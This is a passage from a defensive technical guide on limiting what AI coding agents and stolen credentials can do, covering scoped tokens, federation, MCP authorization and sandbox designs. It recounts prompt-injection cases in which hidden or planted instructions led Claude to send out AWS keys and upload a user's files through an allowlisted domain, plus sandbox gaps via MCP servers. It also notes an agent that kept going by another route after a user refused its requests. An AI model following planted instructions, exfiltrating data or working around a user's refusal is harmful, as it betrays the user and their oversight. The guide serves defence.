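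These results suggest that prompts should be rare and explain the consequences. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that a prompt should show whether the user can undo the action. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit they had set. A refusal is more reliable when the broker turns it into a rule that blocks the action whichever tool the agent tries next.

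## Limiting what a stolen credential can do

A broker keeps a key away from the agent, but attackers can also steal keys from the services that store them. In October 2026, attackers broke into several platforms that host AI applications and copied keys that customers had saved there. A team should assume that someone will eventually steal each of its credentials, and ask what the thief could do with it.

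Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign, uncovered by Amazon, in which attackers used AI agents to collect keys from exposed AI applications. The agents graded each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. Amazon learned this from the agents' records, and it cautions that the attackers did not necessarily breach every target listed there.

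### Scope, audience, expiry, revocation and spending caps

Suppose a company's agent reads invoices from an accounting service and summarises them with an AI model. It needs a token for the accounting service and a key for the model.

The scope of a credential is the set of actions it permits. If the accounting token permits only reading invoices, a thief can read them but can't pay them. Scope is easy to misjudge because a modest permission can lead to a much larger one. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* reports a break-in that the security company Sysdig observed. The attacker found an AWS key in a storage folder left open to the public. The key had limited permissions, but it allowed changes to the code of an existing cloud function that could create administrator keys. The attacker had full control of the account in under ten minutes. The owner could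 have prevented this step by letting the key run the function but not edit it.

The audience of a token is the service it is meant for. The accounting service should refuse a token issued for the company's calendar, even if the same login system issues tokens for both. Otherwise, anyone who breaks into the calendar can use the tokens it receives to read the accounts.

Expiry limits how long a stolen token works, but it does little against an attacker who needs only ten minutes, especially one who uses that time to create keys that last longer. Short-lived tokens therefore also need a narrow scope. If the client gets new tokens with a refresh token that lasts for months, an attacker can steal that instead.

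Revoking a stolen key makes every copy of it useless, but teams often delay because they fear breaking the programs that use it. According to Model Context Protocol, revoking a token with very broad permissions disrupts every task that depends on it. A company that gives each agent its own narrow credential can revoke one agent's credential without stopping the other agents.

A spending cap matters most for AI keys, because a thief can resell access to the model at the owner's expense. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) cites a case from Google's threat researchers in which an attacker made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. At that rate, a cap of $1,000 a day would have stopped the calls after about half a minute. The cap has to block further requests, since an email alert may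 go unread overnight. A cap also lets a thief halt the owner's application by using up the day's budget, but that usually costs the owner less than an unlimited bill.

### Why an agent needs its own identity

When an agent uses its user's login, the accounting service logs the agent's actions as the user's, and an administrator can't cut off the agent without locking out the user as well. If the agent has its own account, it can have fewer permissions than its user, and the log shows which of them did what.

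Companies with many agents often give them all one shared credential. According to *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an early draft of a possible internet standard, this happens because employees create agents as they need them, perhaps one for each chat channel or code repository, but usually lack the authority to issue credentials for the services those agents use. With a shared credential, the services cannot distinguish one agent's actions from another's.

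In a draft, Carleton proposes that the platform hosting the agents confirm each agent's identity. An administrator at the company using the agents tells a service once to trust the platform. After that, whenever an agent needs access, the platform signs a short statement containing the agent's permanent identifier, and the service's login system exchanges the statement for a short-lived token. In the draft's example, the statement is valid for 300 seconds. When the company retires an agent, the platform stops signing statements for it. The login system issues no refresh tokens, so access ends once the last token expires. Carleton works at Anthropic, but the draft does not represent Anthropic's position, and most of its security section is still a list of topics.

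Giving agents separate identities can cause a confused-deputy problem. If an agent is allowed to read every invoice, an employee who is allowed to read only some of them can ask the agent for the rest. The accounting service therefore needs the identities of both the employee and the agent. Carleton's draft doesn't cover agents that act for a user, but it refers to existing standards that allow a token to identify both.

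### Workload identity federation step by step

A workload is a program or job that runs without a person at the keyboard. Workload identity federation lets it use an identity it already has, such as the one its build system gives it, in place of a stored key. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes how this works for Claude. Take a nightly job on GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, in which an agent reviews the day's code changes:

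1. An administrator creates a service account, which is an account for a program, and gives it only the roles the job needs.
2. The administrator adds a rule that links the account to an outside identity, such as jobs that GitHub runs for one particular repository.
3. When the job runs, it asks GitHub for an identity token. This is a signed statement that includes details such as the repository and the service the token is for.
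4. The job sends the identity token to Anthropic, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with the rule.
5. If they match, Anthropic returns a short-lived access token with the service account's roles. Such tokens typically last an hour or less, and a longer job can repeat the exchange.

The job never stores an Anthropic key, so nobody can commit one to the repository by accident. An access token that ends up in a transcript or build log soon expires. OpenAI's *workload identity federation* offers a similar exchange for its API and Codex.

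Federation replaces the stored key with a rule about which jobs can get a token, so the risk moves to how that rule is written. If the administrator accepts jobs from the company's whole GitHub account instead of one repository, an attacker who controls any repository in the account can get a token.

Federation also needs a platform that can attest to the program's identity. Anthropic's *Authentication* recommends federation for production systems on cloud platforms and for automated builds, but lists ordinary API keys as the best choice for local development, prototypes and scripts. Many coding agents run on developers' laptops, where long-lived keys are still usual.

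### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) uses OAuth to control access to remote servers. The host first contacts the server without a token. The server rejects the request and returns the location of the authorization server that issues its tokens. The response can also name the scope the host needs, such as `files:read`. The host opens a login page in the user's browser, the user approves, and the host receives an access token. The host must send this token in a header with every request and never put it in the URL, because servers often log URLs.

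Each token is for one server. The host must name that server both when it asks for the user's approval and when it collects the token, and the server must reject any token that was not issued for it. Suppose a user connects a file server and a weather server, and the weather server is malicious. The file server won't accept the token that the weather server received from the host. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that this protection depends on the authorization server being able to issue tokens for a single destination. Hosts must name the server even if the authorization server ignores the name.

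A server must not pass the host's token to another service. If the file server stores its files with a cloud storage company, it needs a separate token from that company's authorization server. If it forwarded the host's token, the storage company could log the request under the wrong party. Anyone who obtained the token could also use it directly with the storage company, bypassing the file server's checks and rate limits. With separate tokens, someone who steals the host's token can reach the storage only through the file server.

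The protocol's maintainers want hosts to start with few permissions and ask for more when they need them. If an agent tries to save a file with a read-only token, the server's reply names the missing scope, and the host can ask the user to approve a broader token. But the host is supposed to request the new scope together with all the earlier ones, so by the end of a long session the token may be as broad as if the host had asked for everything at the start. Also, if the server's first reply names no scope, the host requests every scope the server advertises. If the server advertises every possible scope, which the maintainers' guidance lists as a common mistake, hosts can end up with tokens for everything it offers.

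Short token lifetimes are recommended but not required. They are awkward for agents because, as the Agentic AI Foundation notes, an agent's task may run for a long time and need more privileges along the way. A refresh token lets such a task continue without asking the user to log in again. For applications that can't keep a secret of their own, such as desktop programs, the authorization server must replace the refresh token each time the application uses it. If a thief has copied the token, either the thief or the application will eventually present one that is no longer valid, and the server can detect that something is wrong.

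These rules apply only to servers that the host reaches over HTTP, and even there authorization is optional. A local server that communicates over standard input and output is supposed to take its credentials from the environment, where other programs running under the same account can often read them. A user who wants the same protections for a local plugin has to get them from a broker or a sandbox.

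### Two stolen AI keys

Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, listed nine platforms that disclosed security incidents in October 2026. By early November, the list had grown to 14, according to the news site Infobae. Attackers searched for customers' environment variables, especially keys for AI models, according to the public reports. Read and McCarthy, who work at the cloud security company Wiz, traced two companies' keys that had leaked through one of the platforms.

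Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tested both keys with one call each, during a one-minute sweep that covered several organisations. For the next few days, each key received only 14 to 120 calls a day, probably to check that it still worked. So few calls are unlikely to trigger a spending alert.

Heavy use of the first key began on day four. Over 30 hours, the thieves made about 800,000 calls to Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from many companies, and about 90% succeeded. The calls stopped when the owner dealt with the key. The second key appeared on day seven in what looked like a resale pool. Infobae reports that one address made about 1.7 million calls with it in 13 hours, and that more than a million succeeded. At list prices, usage of the two keys came to more than $100,000.

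An hourly token would have prevented all of this bulk use because it would have expired days earlier, though the first test might still have worked. Thieves who knew that the token would expire might have started at once, but they would have had one hour instead of 30 or 13. At the speeds Wiz recorded, they could have made at most 27,000 calls in that hour with the first credential and 131,000 with the second.

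The roughly 1.7 million successful calls across both cases cost $100,000, or about six cents each. If the price was the same in both, a spending cap of $1,000 a day would have stopped the first thief after about 43 minutes and the second after about 13. The cap would have reset each day, and the 30 hours could have touched three calendar days and the 13 hours two, so the thieves could have spent at most $5,000, or about 5% of the actual total. However, both companies also used these keys heavily themselves. If their normal bill was several thousand dollars a day, they would have needed a higher cap, and the thieves could have spent whatever the companies left unused.

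The benefit of narrow scope is harder to assess. The first key's policy allowed almost every model and let the thieves spread their calls across Amazon's regions, so Amazon slowed or rejected only about 6% of the calls for exceeding its limits. Anthropic's Opus models accounted for three quarters of the successful calls, or about 540,000. Restricting the key to one small model would have blocked those calls, but the thieves could have sent the same requests to the permitted model. More than a million calls succeeded with the second key even though it already had restrictions.

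| Limit | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|
| Actual use | 800,000 calls in 30 hours | 1.7 million calls in 13 hours |
| Hourly token, thieves wait for days | No bulk calls succeed | No bulk calls succeed |
| Hourly token, thieves start at once | At most 27,000 calls | At most 131,000 calls |
| Cap of $1,000 a day | Stops after about 43 minutes each day | Stops after about 13 minutes each day |
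| No access to Opus models | Blocks about 540,000 successful calls, unless the thieves switch models | Unknown |

Restricting the key's scope helps less here than it would for most credentials, because the thieves wanted the service the key was meant to provide. With a database token, a single permitted request can copy everything, so neither a cap nor an hourly expiry would help much.

Restricting the keys to certain network addresses might have worked better than any of these. The owners had used both keys heavily from the compromised platform's infrastructure, while the thieves' first test came from a residential address. If the keys had worked only from the platform's addresses, that test would have failed, although an attacker still inside the platform could have sent the calls from there. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other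 AI Platforms* (2026) describes a Cloudflare investigation of a token that had neither address restrictions nor rate limits. Someone used it to send about 400 requests for database copies in an hour. Cloudflare did not confirm whether the requests returned any data.

### When the machine can request its own tokens

Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use a copied credential, but they offer much less protection against malicious code running on a machine that has permission to request new ones.

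On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of `agent-framework`, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Both were offline in about an hour. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) found that the added code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the toolkit. It collected environment variables and credential files, and searched the environments of up to 300 other running processes.

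The malicious code also requested credentials that were not stored anywhere. Azure can attach a managed identity to a machine, which lets programs there request tokens without a password. The code requested these tokens for 12 Azure resources, including storage and the service that holds other secrets. In Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service, it requested the identity tokens used in federation, and the second version did the same in GitHub Actions. A build service identifies the job as a whole, so a malicious package running in the job can request an identity token just as the job's own code can. Where Azure trusted the job, the attacker could have exchanged that token for access to the company's cloud account.

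In Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder argues that a build system that can request tokens "is itself a credential". A team that keeps a list of its secrets should therefore include every machine that can request tokens and what those tokens permit.

Nobody has confirmed that any cloud service issued a token to the malicious code. According to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026), the security company JFrog found a mistake in the Azure DevOps request that would have made it fail, but the build job's own access token could still have leaked through an environment variable. Read established that the free web service to which the attacker sent the stolen data captured at most 50 requests, each of which could contain working credentials for several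 systems.

Anyone who had installed either version needed to replace every key the machine could reach. But if the malicious code was still present, it could collect the new keys the next time Python started, and even the ordinary command for removing the package starts Python. The security company StepSecurity advised users to isolate affected machines before running Python again and to rebuild them from a clean copy. ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that Microsoft also told users to rebuild their environments, because going back to a clean version of the package was not enough.

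Tokens that a cloud service has already issued also keep working after a team replaces a stored key, until they expire or someone revokes them. StepSecurity recommended that teams review which jobs can request identity tokens, which outside identities their cloud accounts trust, and what roles their managed identities have. An attacker with a sufficiently powerful token could have added a new trusted identity or key that would still work after the team replaced all the old secrets. Responders therefore also had to search the cloud account's logs for changes made after the infection.

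A team can limit what such code can request. The job that installs and tests packages rarely needs to log in to the cloud, so the team can reserve that permission for a separate deployment job that installs nothing new. Managed identities need a different approach, because any program on the machine can normally request a token. The machine should either have no such identity or run packages in a sandbox that can't reach the service that issues the tokens.

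## How sandboxes isolate an agent's commands

The malicious code in `agent-framework` could read credential files and request new tokens because it ran with its user's full access. A sandbox removes most of that access while the code runs.

### A boundary instead of a question

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to run a project's tests, and an attacker has tampered with a library the tests load. As soon as the library loads, it tries to read `~/.aws/credentials`, where Amazon's command-line tool stores the user's cloud keys, and then to send the contents to the attacker's server.

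If the host relies on permission prompts, it asks the user to approve a command such as `npm test`. The user wants the tests to run and approves, and the library can then read the keys. A sandbox restricts the command while it runs. A process must go through the operating system to open a file or network connection, and the operating system can refuse. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that the permission check judges a command's text before it runs, while the sandbox constrains the running process even if the command does more than its name suggests.

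A sandbox also works when an attacker fools both the user and the model. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a ready-made prompt. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the AWS credentials file and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's safeguards look for actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the instruction came from the user. The company concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped the theft.

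An agent inside a fixed boundary also needs to ask for permission less often. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. With fewer prompts, users may give each one more attention.

### Why files and network need separate limits

Anthropic considers a sandbox effective only if it limits both file and network access. If it limits only network access, a tampered library can read the user's keys but can't send them from inside the sandbox. It can still add a line to the file that the user's shell runs at startup. The next time the user opens a terminal, that line runs outside the sandbox and sends the keys.

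If the sandbox restricts file access and hides the credentials but leaves network access open, a malicious library can still send out everything the tests have to read, such as the source code and any `.env` file in the project. It can also download more malicious code.

Reading and writing also need separate rules. Several products restrict where a command can write but let it read almost the whole disk. The library can then read the keys, and only the network limit can keep it from sending them out.

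### Rules for individual processes

The lightest sandboxes restrict an ordinary process on the user's own machine. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these limits. Programs make system calls, which are requests to the kernel, to open files, connect to the network or start other programs.

One Linux tool for isolating commands is the namespace, which gives a process its own version of a shared resource, such as the file tree or the network. Bubblewrap is a small program that starts a command in new namespaces. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that OpenAI's Codex uses bubblewrap to give a command a read-only view of the disk with a few writable folders, a network with no outside connection and its own list of processes. A private process list would have stopped the code in `agent-framework` from searching the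 environments of other programs.

Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a program give up access to files without an administrator's help. The restriction also applies to every process the program starts. *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (2025) reports failed attempts to get past it by listing forbidden folders and by using `sudo`, the command that grants administrator rights. The paper also describes using seccomp, a kernel feature that filters system calls, to block UDP, a type of network traffic. Seccomp can forbid one kind of call altogether but can't tell one file path from another, so sandboxes usually combine it with other tools.

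In Claude Code, an optional seccomp filter blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. One such socket controls Docker, which runs containers. Anthropic warns that a process with access to that socket effectively has access to the whole host.

On macOS, the equivalent is Seatbelt. The host starts a command with a profile that lists which operations to allow and deny. Claude Code's profile blocks network connections by default, except to Claude Code's own proxy.

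These rules add little overhead. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a sandbox that combines Landlock and seccomp, measured about 5 milliseconds of extra startup time and no change beyond measurement noise in the throughput of Redis, a common database. Agents run many short commands, and the paper argues that setting up a container or virtual machine is disproportionate for a Python script that finishes in 50 milliseconds.

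The main weakness is that the process shares a kernel with everything else on the machine, so an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw may escape the sandbox. A more common problem is incomplete rules. The process starts with access to the user's real files, and someone has to write a rule for each one it shouldn't read. Claude Code restricts only the credential files that the user names. It does protect files that a command could change to widen its own access, such as Claude Code's settings and the project's Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically).

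Some tools, such as Docker, don't work under these rules, so Claude Code lets users exempt chosen commands. An exempt command runs with the user's full access and without the network limits.

If the developer has turned on Claude Code's sandbox and left its settings alone, the tampered library can read the AWS keys. The sandbox has no direct route to the network, so the library can only try to reach the attacker's server through the proxy, and the result depends on the permission mode. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user about the unfamiliar address, so stopping the theft again depends on a person's attention. In auto mode, a model reviews the addresses that Claude lists for each command, and Claude Code refuses a connection to any other. The developer can avoid the question with a setting that denies every address outside an approved list. Adding `~/.aws` to the forbidden paths prevents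 the library from reading the keys at all.

### Letting some traffic out

Many tests need to download a package or call a service, so cutting off the network completely is often impractical. An egress allowlist instead names the only destinations a sandboxed process may contact, and a proxy outside the sandbox enforces it.

In Claude Code, environment variables direct programs to send their traffic to the proxy, which compares the requested hostname with the list of approved hosts. Programs such as npm and curl follow these variables. Most database drivers and plain SSH ignore them, so they can't connect even to an approved host. The same restriction prevents a malicious program from bypassing the list by ignoring the proxy.

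After a hostname passes the allowlist, the proxy looks up its address and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to local addresses. These include the cloud metadata address, where programs on a cloud machine can request the machine's tokens. If a program requests a numeric address directly, this check doesn't apply, and the allowlist and the permission mode determine whether the connection is allowed.

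Codex has an optional proxy with similar rules. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that a rule for `*.example.com` covers subdomains but not `example.com` itself, and that a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. The proxy also refuses hostnames that lead to private addresses, but OpenAI calls this a best-effort check. An attacker who controls a domain's DNS records can change the address between the check and the connection. OpenAI advises users to also enforce the limits at a lower level of the network if that is a realistic threat. Users have to turn the proxy on separately, and if they enable network access without it, commands can connect to anything.

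Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic by default, so it relies on the hostname the program supplies. On some hosting networks that carry many sites, a program may be able to name an approved site while sending its encrypted request to another. Like a broker's host rules, an allowlist approves whole hosts, so approving `github.com` lets a program upload files to a stranger's account there.

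### Containers

A container is one or more processes with their own file tree and view of the system. It usually starts from an image that contains a program and everything the program needs. The developer mounts the project folder so that its files appear inside the container, and leaves out the rest of the home directory.

The tampered library now fails at its first step, because `~/.aws/credentials` does not exist in the container. The file stays out unless the user deliberately mounts it, whereas under process rules the user had to remember to hide it. But developers often pass keys into a container as environment variables or keep them in the project folder, and the library can read both.

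An ordinary container can also reach the internet, so the library could send out whatever it found. The example containers that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their coding agents therefore include a firewall with an allowlist. Even so, if the user turns off the inner sandbox, OpenAI recommends its container only for trusted repositories, because a malicious project could steal anything available in the container, including the Codex login.

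Containers share the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents in virtual machines, notes that a kernel bug affecting one container affects all of them. Configuration can also weaken the boundary. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* tells users who run its coding agent in a container to share the host's Docker socket if they want the agent to start a sandbox container from there. The outer container can then control the host's Docker, so it offers little protection by itself.

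### A kernel in user space

gVisor addresses the shared kernel. It is a program, written in Go, that takes over the kernel's work for a container. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles them in its own sandboxed kernel, so malicious code has to get through gVisor before it can attack the host's kernel.

Anthropic uses gVisor on its servers for the code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat application, to protect its infrastructure and isolate customers from one another. It says that gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software have been dependable across its products, while a proxy it built itself failed.

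*Tracekit Box* calls gVisor's overhead measurable but gives no figure. *Sandlock* adds that some build tools depend on subtle details of system calls and may run slowly or not work under it. gVisor runs only on Linux, and Gemini CLI uses it only if the user names it.

gVisor doesn't change the outcome for the tampered library as long as the library only reads files and opens connections. The credentials file is missing because of the container, and a firewall still has to block the connection. gVisor matters if the library also tries to exploit the kernel.

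### MicroVMs and Docker Sandboxes

A virtual machine has its own kernel and simulated hardware. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, separates each one from the host. A microVM simulates only a few devices, so it starts faster and gives an attacker less to exploit. *Tracekit Box* reports that Firecracker, a widely used microVM, boots in the low hundreds of milliseconds. The paper's system uses Firecracker because, according to the paper, it provides the strongest isolation among the options that start fast enough to give every job its own machine.

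Docker Sandboxes also use microVMs. Docker divides the protection into five layers:

- **Hypervisor:** Each agent has its own kernel and can't see the host's processes. It may use `sudo` inside, because the boundary is the virtual machine and not the account.
- **Network:** All outgoing TCP traffic, which includes ordinary web traffic, passes through a proxy on the host. UDP is off by default, and sandboxes can't contact each other directly.
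- **Docker Engine:** The sandbox has its own copy of Docker, so the agent can build and run containers without the host's socket.
- **Workspace:** The user chooses whether the agent gets no host folder, the real project folder or a private clone of the repository.
- **Credentials:** The host's credential proxy keeps stored keys out of the virtual machine.

In a Docker sandbox, the tampered library finds no AWS file. If it tries to send out other data, the proxy blocks the connection unless a rule allows the destination. Taking over the virtual machine would not help the library change the proxy's rules, because the proxy runs on the host.

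The workspace is the most exposed layer. If the real project folder is mounted, the library can change a build file or Git hook, which may then run on the host when the developer next builds or commits. Docker advises users to review these files as they would a contribution from a stranger. Git hooks need a separate check because they don't appear in an ordinary diff. In clone mode, the agent can't modify the original repository, but it can still read the whole folder, including a `.env` file that Git ignores.

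The extra running time can be small next to the time an agent spends waiting for its model. *Airlock* (2026) measured a design that splits the OpenClaw agent between two virtual machines. The split raised local processing time per task by a third, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. Total time rose by only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because model calls took up more than 70% of it. Local tool calls took 39% longer for network-heavy tasks but no longer for disk-heavy ones. These figures describe one design and don't apply to microVMs in general.

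Developers may notice the functions an agent loses in a sandbox more than the added delay. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 tests of what a coding agent can do inside microVM sandboxes for macOS. Docker Sandboxes and the paper's own SideKernel each passed 19, and three others each passed 12. The paper cautions that the products serve different purposes and that the results apply only to the barriers it tested.

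Anthropic had other problems with Cowork, its agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. At first the agent itself also ran there, so the application was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic says this is not the same as live monitoring.

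| Isolation | Kernel | The library reads the AWS file | The library contacts an unknown server | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Host's | Succeeds | Succeeds | None |
| Process rules (Claude Code, sandbox on) | Host's | Succeeds unless the user forbids the path | Needs approval | About 5 ms per start in *Sandlock* |
| Container | Host's | Fails unless the user mounts the file | Succeeds unless a firewall blocks it | Building and starting an image |
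| Container with gVisor | gVisor's, on top of the host's | Fails unless the user mounts the file | Succeeds unless a firewall blocks it | Slower system calls, some incompatible tools |
| MicroVM (Docker Sandboxes) | Its own | Fails unless the user mounts the file | Fails unless a rule allows it | A boot of a few hundred ms for Firecracker |

### Defaults in three coding agents

A sandbox protects only users who have it turned on. The defaults below come from each company's documentation and may change with any release.

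| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of documentation | October 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes | No |
| Writing, with the sandbox on | Working folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user adds | Current folder and temporary folders | Project folder (macOS) |
| Reading, with the sandbox on | Nearly the whole computer, including credential files | The whole disk (Linux) | Most files (macOS) |
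| Network, with the sandbox on | No domains approved at first | Off | Open (macOS) |
| What the sandbox covers | Shell commands and the processes they start | Commands the model generates and the processes they start | The whole program or individual tools, depending on the setting |

Of the three, only Codex would by default stop the library from sending the keys out. The library could read the keys, but it would have no network connection. Codex starts in this mode when the folder is under version control, and it recommends read-only access otherwise. It asks for approval before it runs a command that needs the network, so the library could still send the keys out if the user approved network access for the tests.

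Claude Code users turn the sandbox on with the `/sandbox` command or a setting. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. On Windows, it sandboxes commands only when run inside the Linux subsystem. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. If a permission rule already allows the command, the retry runs without a prompt. Administrators can use settings to prevent Claude Code from starting without a sandbox and to block these retries.

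Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* lists two kinds of sandbox, one for the whole program and one for individual tools such as the shell. Neither is on by default. On a Mac, the whole-program sandbox's default profile restricts writing but allows broad reading and network access, so the tampered library could still steal the keys. Google offers stricter profiles, including one that limits reading and sends traffic through a proxy.

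Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* announced that Gemini CLI would stop working for free, Pro and Ultra accounts on 18 June 2026. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reports that organisations with certain licences and people with paid API keys kept access. Google's tutorial for the replacement, *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*, shows sandbox mode as off in its list of settings.

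Claude Code's sandbox covers only some of the code a plugin can run. A skill's script normally runs from the agent's shell, so the sandbox covers it. Local MCP servers start outside that shell and keep the user's full access, as do hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead. A malicious local MCP server could therefore steal a developer's AWS keys even with the sandbox on.

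To cover these parts too, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program. Anthropic says the sandbox for shell commands is not enough for fully unattended work. Docker Sandboxes contain the whole agent, but local MCP servers that users register through Docker's gateway still run on the host.

Some coding agent developers don't think a built-in sandbox is worth having. *Harness Engineering* found that the agents with their own sandboxes needed thousands of lines of code for them. Hermes, one of the largest agents in the study, has no built-in sandbox but can run its commands in a separate environment. The documentation for another agent, PI, argues that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Claude Code's treatment of MCP servers lends some support to that argument,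 but a user who knows the limits of a partial sandbox is still safer with it than without it.

### Disposable environments

A sandbox limits what malicious code can reach but does not remove the code. On a developer's laptop, code like that in `agent-framework` could run again day after day. A disposable environment is a machine or container that a system creates for one job and then destroys, along with any malicious code inside. The next job starts from a clean copy.

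*Tracekit Box* gives each job its own microVM, and claude.ai keeps a container's files for only one session. Docker Sandboxes last until the user deletes them. Docker's *Default security posture* explains that installed packages and changed settings survive when a sandbox stops and restarts. Deleting the sandbox removes the virtual machine but not the mounted project folder or the store of skills that sandboxes can share. That store is read-only by default, but if the user lets one sandbox write to it, malicious code in that sandbox can alter the skills that other sandboxes load.

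OpenAI's cloud version of Codex runs each job in two phases. In the setup phase, the container can use the network and any secrets the user has configured, so that it can install the project's dependencies. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default. The tampered library may therefore have access to both secrets and the network if it acts during installation, but to neither if it waits until the tests run. Users should give the setup phase only the secrets that installation requires.

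Deleting a sandbox cannot reverse effects outside it, such as the theft of a key or a change the agent pushed to a shared repository.

Fresh environments also take time to prepare, mostly to load libraries and data. *Readie* (2026) describes a system that keeps snapshots of containers with common packages already in memory. For each script, it picks a small snapshot that contains most of what the script needs and clones a new container from it. In a test with 15,000 scripts, this shortened both startup time and total running time. However, a snapshot preserves everything in the original container, so if it includes a poisoned package, every container cloned from it will too.

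## What sandboxes leave exposed

A sandbox can enforce all its rules and still fail to protect the user, often because its designers left a tool outside the boundary or let something through that an attacker can also use.

### Tools that run outside the boundary

Suppose a developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox and blocks shell commands from reading `~/.ssh`, the folder that holds private login keys. The developer also installs a local MCP server for Git, which runs outside the sandbox with the user's full access. If hidden text on a web page leads the agent to request a key in `~/.ssh` from that server, the server may return it, putting the key in the agent's context even though no sandboxed command opened the file. This is a confused deputy attack, which can work even if the server's author meant no harm.

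Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, looked for servers with this weakness. They catalogued 21,097 MCP servers from nine registries and managed to start and classify 4,806. Of these, 787 (16.4%) showed some ability to handle files although their main purpose was something else. These servers warrant a closer look but are not necessarily vulnerable, because some may need to handle files for legitimate reasons, such as saving notes between sessions.

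The team then ran selected tools, planting a fake credential outside the folders each tool needed and making three requests. The first asked for the credential with no sandbox around the server. The second was an ordinary request inside a sandbox, and the third repeated the malicious request there. A case counted as confirmed only if the first request succeeded, the second worked normally and the third revealed nothing. The team confirmed 150 cases. In 136, the planted text appeared in the server's reply, and in the rest the team relied on other evidence, such as a changed file.

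All 150 attacks failed once the server itself was in a sandbox, but a case counted only if the sandbox stopped the attack. The experiment shows that the flaws were real and that a sandbox could block the attacks without breaking the ordinary request. It doesn't show how often a sandbox would fail or what share of all servers have such flaws. A language model drafted the rules for what each tool should reach, and the team did not measure how accurate those drafts were.

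Huang and colleagues describe two flaws in Anthropic's Git server. One tool prepared files for a commit without checking that they belonged to the repository, so a private key from elsewhere on the disk could appear in the displayed changes. Another tool could turn any folder into a repository, including one that held keys, and the server's other tools would then show its files because they were now inside a repository. New versions of the server fixed the first tool and removed the second.

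A server's author can check each path, but such checks are easy to get wrong. In 38 of the 150 cases, the code already contained a check and the malicious request got past it. An operating system limit on the server's process doesn't depend on the author's code. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that users can run an MCP server inside the same sandbox program that Claude Code uses for shell commands, which could let the developer confine the Git server to the project folder.

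Some MCP servers are hard to confine. Anthropic first ran local ones inside Cowork's virtual machine and later moved them out. Inside it, they were harder to audit, broke when the virtual machine changed, and could not work with local programs such as databases. Administrators now decide which servers to allow, as they would for any other software. A server that has to run on the host should use an account with as few permissions as possible. A database server, for example, can log in with read-only rights.

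### Approved destinations that accept uploads

Cowork's virtual machine has an egress allowlist that must include `api.anthropic.com` because the agent can't work without Anthropic's models. An outsider reported to Anthropic that this opening was enough to steal files, even though the sandbox "worked perfectly," as the company later wrote. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's storage service with that key. The proxy let the upload through to the attacker's account because the destination was on the allowlist.

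Anthropic concluded that approving a domain also approves every function the domain offers. It added a proxy inside the virtual machine that inspects requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those carrying the token issued to that machine. The proxy runs there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

The allowlist therefore has to limit which accounts a program can reach, as well as which addresses. A broker can do this for other services. Docker's credential proxy overwrites the authorization header, so an upload to a service it manages should go to the user's own account, whatever key the program put in that header. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, so Anthropic advises Claude Code users who need stronger guarantees to replace the built-in proxy with one that decrypts traffic.

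Some destinations accept data without a login, for instance through a public form, so checking the account can't help there. Leaving them off the list of approved destinations is safer. A team whose tests only download packages can approve a download-only mirror instead of the public registry.

### Project files that run later

A coding agent needs to write to the project folder, but some files there, such as Git hooks, later run outside the sandbox with the developer's full rights. Commands in editor tasks and agent settings can too.

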